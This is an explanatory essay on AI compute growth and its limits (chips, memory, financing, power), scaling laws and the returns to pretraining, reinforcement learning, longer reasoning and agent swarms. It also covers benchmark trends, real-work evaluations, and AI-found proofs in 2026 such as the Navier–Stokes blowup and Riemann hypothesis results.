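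Agents worsen the memory shortage because they keep so much text in memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components. The shortage also affected customers. Anthropic restricted use at busy times from March 2026, and OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other work. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

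Sources disagree about whether money was also a bottleneck. The Information argues that capital has become a tighter limit than compute, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues the opposite, using Anthropic's borrowing as evidence. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly the whole amount: $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

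Much of that lending depended on guarantees. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also comes later in the order of repayment, pays 8.5%. Google gave similar support to the data-centre loans. The case is good evidence that lenders were willing to lend in 2026 but weaker evidence about 2030, because a slump in AI would hurt Broadcom and Google, which profit from the projects they guarantee, just when lenders needed their help.

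### Five more years at the same rate

If the computing power sold each year grew 2.5-fold annually for five more years, it would rise about 98-fold. Spending would rise less, because a dollar buys more performance each year. Epoch AI estimates that this performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a dollar would buy 7.3 times as much performance after five years, so annual spending on chips would have to rise about 13-fold, or between 8-fold and 21-fold across Epoch's range.

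Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion of chip purchases in 2025. A 13-fold increase would bring that to about $2.6 trillion in 2030 at 2025 prices, excluding servers, networks and buildings. If American investment in AI infrastructure also rose 13-fold from its level in early 2026, it would equal about 18% of today's GDP.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study of AI supercomputers that found it rose 1.34-fold a year, or 4.3-fold over five years. If the total stock of compute also grew 98-fold, it would need about 23 times as much power. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and servers, cooling and other overheads roughly double that. Power demand would therefore rise from about 20 gigawatts to about 450, close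 to the average electricity use of the United States.

At the record-breaking sites, computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power every ten, which implies a slightly higher efficiency gain of about 1.4-fold a year. Even at that rate, the total would reach about 330 gigawatts. The Information quotes a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand in 2030. If AI chips used all of that, with the lower efficiency gain, their total computing power could only double each year.

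Sites already under construction also suggest slower growth. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the largest site's power doubled every ten months from New Carlisle's present size, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by then. A larger project could still appear, because Epoch AI lists only those where building has begun. But Fairwater's size almost exactly matches an older, slower trend. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers were doubling every year and projected that they would reach 9 gigawatts in 2030, which implies 2.25 gigawatts in 2028.

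Growth of 2.5-fold a year will therefore probably not last until 2030, unless efficiency improves much faster or AI earns enough to pay for a far larger build-out. Computing power would still grow, but more slowly. Even if spending on chips stopped rising, the computing power sold each year would increase by about half annually for as long as the price trend held.

A single company's growth can slow even while the industry keeps its pace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because OpenAI took a growing share of the world's chips. If a company started with a tenth of the world's computing power and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have all of it in about five years.

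### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The horizon Y depends on the compute C used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency A of its algorithms:

Y = F(A × C).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Writing E for that experimental compute, the model borrows a standard equation from the economics of research:

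dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms can improve at a steady percentage rate only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a company's compute, both C and E grow in proportion to the total.

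From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon each grew at a roughly constant rate. In the model, this can happen only if F is a power law, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. A goal that is three doublings away when growth halves would arrive 21 months late, and one that is six doublings away would arrive 42 months late. The delays are longer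 if returns to compute are falling. With a version of F that flattens out, week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

These dates depend on strong assumptions. The model treats compute, not researchers, as the limit on better algorithms, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Including human staff in the model changes the result little, and halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%. Treating AI systems as staff whose numbers can multiply could change the result much more.

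The historical data can't confirm the causal claim either, because anything else that grew steadily over those years would fit the horizon equally well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line that levelled off somewhat at the top. They rightly call this consistent with the model but not decisive, because the comparison tests only the effect of training compute, not the link between experiments and better algorithms.

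Newer measurements cast some doubt on the proportional rule. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's, they would have been under six hours by May 2026. By then METR was having trouble measuring horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models were well ahead of the trend. Chip sales show no matching acceleration. If task length can grow faster without faster growth in compute, a slowdown in compute growth may delay progress by fewer years than the model predicts.

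## How much capability extra compute buys

If the length of tasks that AI can do is growing faster than compute, each unit of compute must yield more capability than it used to. Developers use compute to train a model to predict text, train it further by trial and error, let it reason for longer and run many copies of it at once. All four uses have diminishing returns, though at very different rates, and better algorithms keep raising those returns.

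### What a scaling law measures

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. It processes an enormous amount of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

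To find a scaling law, researchers train many models with different amounts of compute, test each on text it has never seen, and fit a curve to the losses. The usual curve is

L = E + k / C^α,

where L is the loss, C the training compute and k a constant. The floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can be sure which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next. The rest of the loss, L − E, is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks.

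In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. They did not fit a minimum loss, so they treated all of the loss as reducible. Under their law, doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

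Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of the Chinchilla law. They fitted the number of connections in the model, N, and the number of training tokens, D, separately:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

If N and D grow in the best proportion, the reducible error falls with an exponent of about 0.15, and halving it takes only about 90 times the compute. The floor explains much of the difference between 90 and a million. Under Hoffmann's formula, only 35% of the loss is reducible at 10²⁰ FLOP, a typical scale for the experiments of 2020. At that scale, a curve fitted to the whole loss would have a slope of 0.35 × 0.15, or about 0.05.

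Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows elevenfold a year. At that rate, the reducible error would halve in about six years under the older exponent and in less than two under the newer one. Neither exponent shows how close today's models are to the irreducible error, which varies with the text. OpenAI admits it does not know the lowest loss achievable on its own test data, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

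### Why a small drop in loss can matter

A large drop in the reducible loss can look small in the total, because most of the total is an irreducible floor. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test the formula, and only 0.25 of that is reducible. A hundred times more compute would halve the reducible part but lower the total by less than 7%.

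Small improvements in predicting each token also compound over a long text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models on computer code from its own projects. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the later model, which makes the right text of 100 tokens about three million times more probable. The chance of completing a proof or a program can therefore rise sharply while the average prediction improves only a little, as with the long tasks that Sinha and colleagues studied.

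Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but nobody has a reliable way to predict from the loss which skills the model will have. Pachocki expects new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Learning by trial and error

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checker marks the attempt, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability without changing the pretraining loss. A Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's in-house version of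 the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. They score far above GPT-4o, though their loss is practically the same. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss as each other, 0.279, but score 130 and 140.5 respectively.

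These gains took little compute because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning is inherently wasteful. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may return only a pass or fail after thousands of tokens of work, which is at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each attempt yields 0.08 bits on average.

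In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated the returns from charts OpenAI had published for o1. About 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from roughly 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that an improvement as large as a new GPT generation, which takes about 100 times more pretraining, would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate combines several rough comparisons and relies on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. His point about budgets is more reliable. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is easy to fund while it costs little, but once it costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase multiplies the whole training budget several times.

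Khatri, Madaan and colleagues directly measured how success rates change with training compute in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Success rates followed an S-curve, levelling off at a ceiling for each training recipe on the problems the model practised. Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. Each ceiling applies to a particular recipe and model, and developers have kept producing better recipes and models.

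### Thinking for longer

A trained model can also use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's charts for o1 show its AIME accuracy rising from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute grew 100-fold. The line looks straight because the compute axis is logarithmic, and Ord has warned that such charts make exponentially rising costs look like steady progress. The user pays for this compute again with every question, whereas a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users.

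The effects of longer reasoning and reinforcement learning are hard to separate, because a model has to learn to use extra thinking time. Ord believes that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning up to late 2025 came from teaching models to do this. If so, part of the apparent improvement in models came from using more compute on each answer.

### Many attempts and many agents

The simplest way to use many copies of a model is to have each one try the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

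1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of producing the correct answer, a hundred attempts raise the chance of getting it at least once to 63%. More attempts don't help if the chance is zero. Someone or something must also recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts improve a language model's results. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. Automatic tests could identify the working repairs. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, choosing the most common answer stopped improving results after at most a few hundred attempts.

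Converting such results to odds, as Ord did for chess, puts them on a common scale.

| Use of extra compute | Measured change | Odds of success per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points for 10× | ×4 |
| Longer reasoning, o1 on AIME | 20% to 80% for 100× | ×4 |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 on AIME | 33% to 66% for 100× | ×2 |
| Repeated attempts at software bugs | 15.9% to 56% for 250× | ×2.2 |

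The tests differ and each result covers only a limited range, so the table can't be used to rank the results precisely. In every case, the odds of success grow more slowly than the compute, but steadily enough that extra compute is worth paying for while it is cheap.

Agents can also divide a job among themselves, but the evidence on how much this helps is more disputed. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mainly gets many problems solved sooner, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew to 124 times its earlier level, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6 times. If that relationship were a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take over a thousand times as many tokens.

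That figure is weaker evidence about agents than it looks. Experiments need their own chips, so a chip shortage could have held the number down however good the agents were. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments improved. Naam acknowledges that experimental data on large groups of agents are scarce and that the returns may change.

Some of the evidence for swarms fits his distinction between speed and intelligence. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained one model to direct a group of others, which cut waiting time by a factor of 4.5. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a demonstration that Anthropic described to the Hindustan Times, in which Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days, or about 22 years of agent time, and produced a working operating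 system. The coordination was impressive, but engineers have known how to build operating systems for decades, and much of the work divides into separate parts.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an old question about the equations of fluid flow, is harder for Naam to explain because press reports credited it to a swarm of 10,000 agents. A fair test would compare the swarm with one agent given the same total compute and more time, but no such comparison is available for this result.

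Kim, Gu and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on a much smaller scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Naam's scepticism seems right for sequential work, but the case against large swarms is much weaker for problems that can be split up or attacked from many directions.

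### How fast capability has risen

Progress is hard to track over several years because individual tests stop being informative. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 such tests into one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

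score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b a slope, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all 1,324 scores together. Two models then become comparable even if they have no test in common.

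On this scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale also matches METR's time horizons fairly well. A gain of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long, so at this yearly rate task length doubles about every four months.

A single capability score can't show how a model's strengths vary by task. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that uses images. More recently, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall Epoch index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed the Claude model on software by 164 to 167.

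Epoch AI measured the 90% speed-up from April 2024 on the same kind of index. It later compared eight possible curves and found that two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for models that reason at length and one for models that do not. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months, so the data can't show how much each contributed. The speed-up is also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and it may be smaller elsewhere.

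Public models have since kept to roughly the faster pace. The best score rose from 132 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 166 about a year later. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026 (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

Unreleased models may be improving faster. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's in-house index, the score of its best internal model rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November. Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, scored 179.4.

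### Hardware or algorithms

Chinchilla illustrates algorithmic progress. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many connections but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with the best balance of size and text could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute, a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11-fold per year, the product of a 1.5-fold gain in compute per dollar, a 2.5-fold gain in spending and a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. These gains multiply because developers spend more dollars, each dollar buys more operations, and each operation does more useful work. On a logarithmic scale, where the gains add, cheaper compute contributes 17% of the growth, higher spending 38% and better algorithms 45%.

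The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. Ho and colleagues put it at about six instead of three. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a much higher figure, but for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. The small model's training compute then looks low because it excludes the compute used to train the large one. A 60-fold gain in catching up therefore doesn't mean that the best models advance as if compute had grown 60-fold.

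The capability gain that appears to come from a given increase in effective compute depends on which factor is used. The last column shows the implied growth in task length for a tenfold increase in effective compute. It is 10 raised to an exponent, which is the logarithm of the 7.6-fold yearly growth in task length divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Growth in effective compute | Share due to algorithms | Task length per tenfold effective compute |
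|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 11× | 45% | ×7 |
| 6× | 22× | 58% | ×4.5 |
| 60× | 225× | 76% | ×2.4 |

The observed gains in capability are the same whichever estimate of algorithmic progress is used, so a higher estimate implies that each unit of effective compute contributed less to them. High estimates are therefore less encouraging about future returns than they first appear.

Gains from better algorithms also depend partly on hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help only in large training runs. In an invented example, a new design is only 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If compute had stayed at the lower level, researchers would have had little reason to adopt it. Davidson thinks this effect distorts measured progress only slightly when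 companies measure it every few months, as he guesses they do, but no company has published the data that would settle the question.

Diminishing returns also soften the effect of losing compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than one might expect. At 11-fold growth a year, a company that suddenly had half the training compute would fall only about three and a half months behind. It would fall further behind later if it also had to cut the experiments that produce better algorithms.

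### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude releases with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models were the best in the world at the time, and outsiders had usually overestimated their compute.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Claude model below 10²⁶ FLOP therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Under Hoffmann's law, five times the compute lowers the reducible error by only about 22%. Compute in the final training run can't explain most of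 the progress since then.

Transformer reports that each of OpenAI's earlier GPT generations used about 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 but scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

Kaplan said "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov noted in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic also has an interest in looking efficient, but it released the figure while arguing for a lower legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish, another co-founder, said this threshold might burden Anthropic more than most competitors, IT之家 reported.

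Compute still matters when a training run is modest. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to test ideas, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A company can use most of its chips to find a better training method and relatively few for the run that uses it. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

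Pretraining has also started to improve faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) gives his reading in the title of his response, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI attributes the speedup mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, so it gives hardware a larger role than Kaplan does.

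According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Figures from Anthropic, which come from different data, suggest that part of the bend is real. Anthropic's best loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months to April 2026 and by 0.025 in the following seven, about twice as fast. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the speedup because it includes unreleased models only at the end, and even so the speedup is far less than sevenfold.

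No capability index has sped up sevenfold either. This could reflect diminishing returns, with each further drop in loss bringing less capability, or reinforcement learning may have raised capability earlier without changing the loss.

### Benchmarks and real work

Better scores are useful only if they carry over to work that people need done. Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

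In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to distinguish one AI from another, not to match what a job requires. They favour questions that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Office work also requires a model to find background information itself, use tools and deal with details the task leaves unresolved.

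Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the pass mark is strict, since work with 82% of the required qualities still fails. If the two rounds are comparable, the 17-point rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 also shows that performance on real work can improve quickly. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had a month earlier, even though OpenAI had improved its pretraining in between.

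Most of the models' mistakes on research tasks were errors of judgement. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble identifying the important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. More attempts and more agents help little with these errors, because a model that can't recognise the best answer can't reliably pick it.

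## Problems that can be solved and checked inside a computer

In mathematics, other software can check a model's proof line by line, so the model doesn't need good judgement to recognise a correct answer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science as fields where all the research can happen inside a computer. The problem, the proposed solutions and the decisive checks are all data, so one attempt can guide the next at machine speed, without waiting for an experiment. If more computing power brings unlimited capability anywhere, it should do so in these fields.

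### Why exact checking makes compute useful

Many AI-written proofs now come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing out every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove.

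Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. With a perfect check, its developer can run a million attempts and trust every one that passes. But if the check passes 1% of the wrong attempts, about 99 of every 100 that pass are wrong, and running more attempts doesn't improve that proportion.

Most software lies somewhere between these two cases. Compilers and tests catch many errors within seconds, and when the job is to translate an existing program, the new version's output can be checked against the old one's. Genewein and colleagues mention Bun, a program of 500,000 lines that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and they can't show whether anyone will want the program.

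Search combined with exact scoring produced useful results before 2026. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic scorer evaluates the new versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. When mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, it slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. The main gain was that a small team could cover more problems.

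### What AI proved in 2026

The problems that AI solved in 2026 were much harder. One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid treated as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that it can when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. For every positive viscosity, there is a solution that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in a finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. Two of the four official versions of the prize problem allow such a force. The theorem does not cover a fluid without one. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

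A group of about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million for each agent in that group. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

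Agents found the proof, but OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes some important choices people made along the way. OpenAI first set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. After nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, giving it most of the compute. Staff also gave different groups different versions of the question and passed the best ideas between groups.

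On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the average result took as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions, including a result on the zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others may contain errors.

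The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems, but this is only a rough success rate, because one family can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. It is also unclear how much compute the failed attempts used. If each of them also took three hours, the total was about 32 hours of compute per family. Willison (2026) raised the same issue in August, when OpenAI solved ten old problems for less than $2,000 each but did not say how many others it had tried. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the compute used on each problem in the October collection. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland therefore advised treating the single-prompt claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model. His caution applies to the prompting and compute behind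 the results, since a proof that passes the Lean check is correct however many attempts it took.

The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest possible network in which no point has more than d links and any two points are at most k steps apart. A computer can check a proposed network exactly by measuring the distances between its points. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 combinations of d and k. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements between the start of 2026 and 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. Replacements became more frequent as better AI systems arrived, but the historical log is incomplete and does not establish that AI caused the increase. Some entries can never change because the known network has already reached the maximum possible size. With three links per point and at most two steps between points, a network can have at most 10 points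 (one at the centre, its three neighbours and two more beyond each neighbour), and mathematicians have known a network of that size since the nineteenth century.

The most famous result of the year was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859. The zeros of the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis states that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove this in August but raised the proven share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October collection included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the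 full hypothesis in about six weeks, and Alpöge published it on 20 November. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions.

In practice, the hypothesis guarantees a limit on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the usual formula for estimating their number is off by only 38,262 (Freedom Bunker, *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?*, 2026). In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error can't exceed (√x ln x)/(8π) for any x above a few thousand, which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. The guarantee now holds even for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

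Alpöge's proof took up 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. Four days after that, Anthropic staff and Claude published a version with only 76,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which also reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has explained the central argument in 15 steps. The first version was more than 200 times longer than it had to be, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is.

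Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting, Claude supplied the decisive step, and Claude far outpaced him near the end. People may have been close to a proof on their own. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had written a 900-page draft that mathematicians are still working through.

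### What no computer can do, or not quickly

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that reads another program's code, predicts whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite of the prediction. Given its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on speed or memory, so more compute can't get around it. A few years earlier, Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This applies to Lean's axioms too.

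Turing's theorem rules out a method that can determine whether any given program will stop, but particular cases may still be solvable. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain program that searches for a counterexample never stops. The November proof settled that case.

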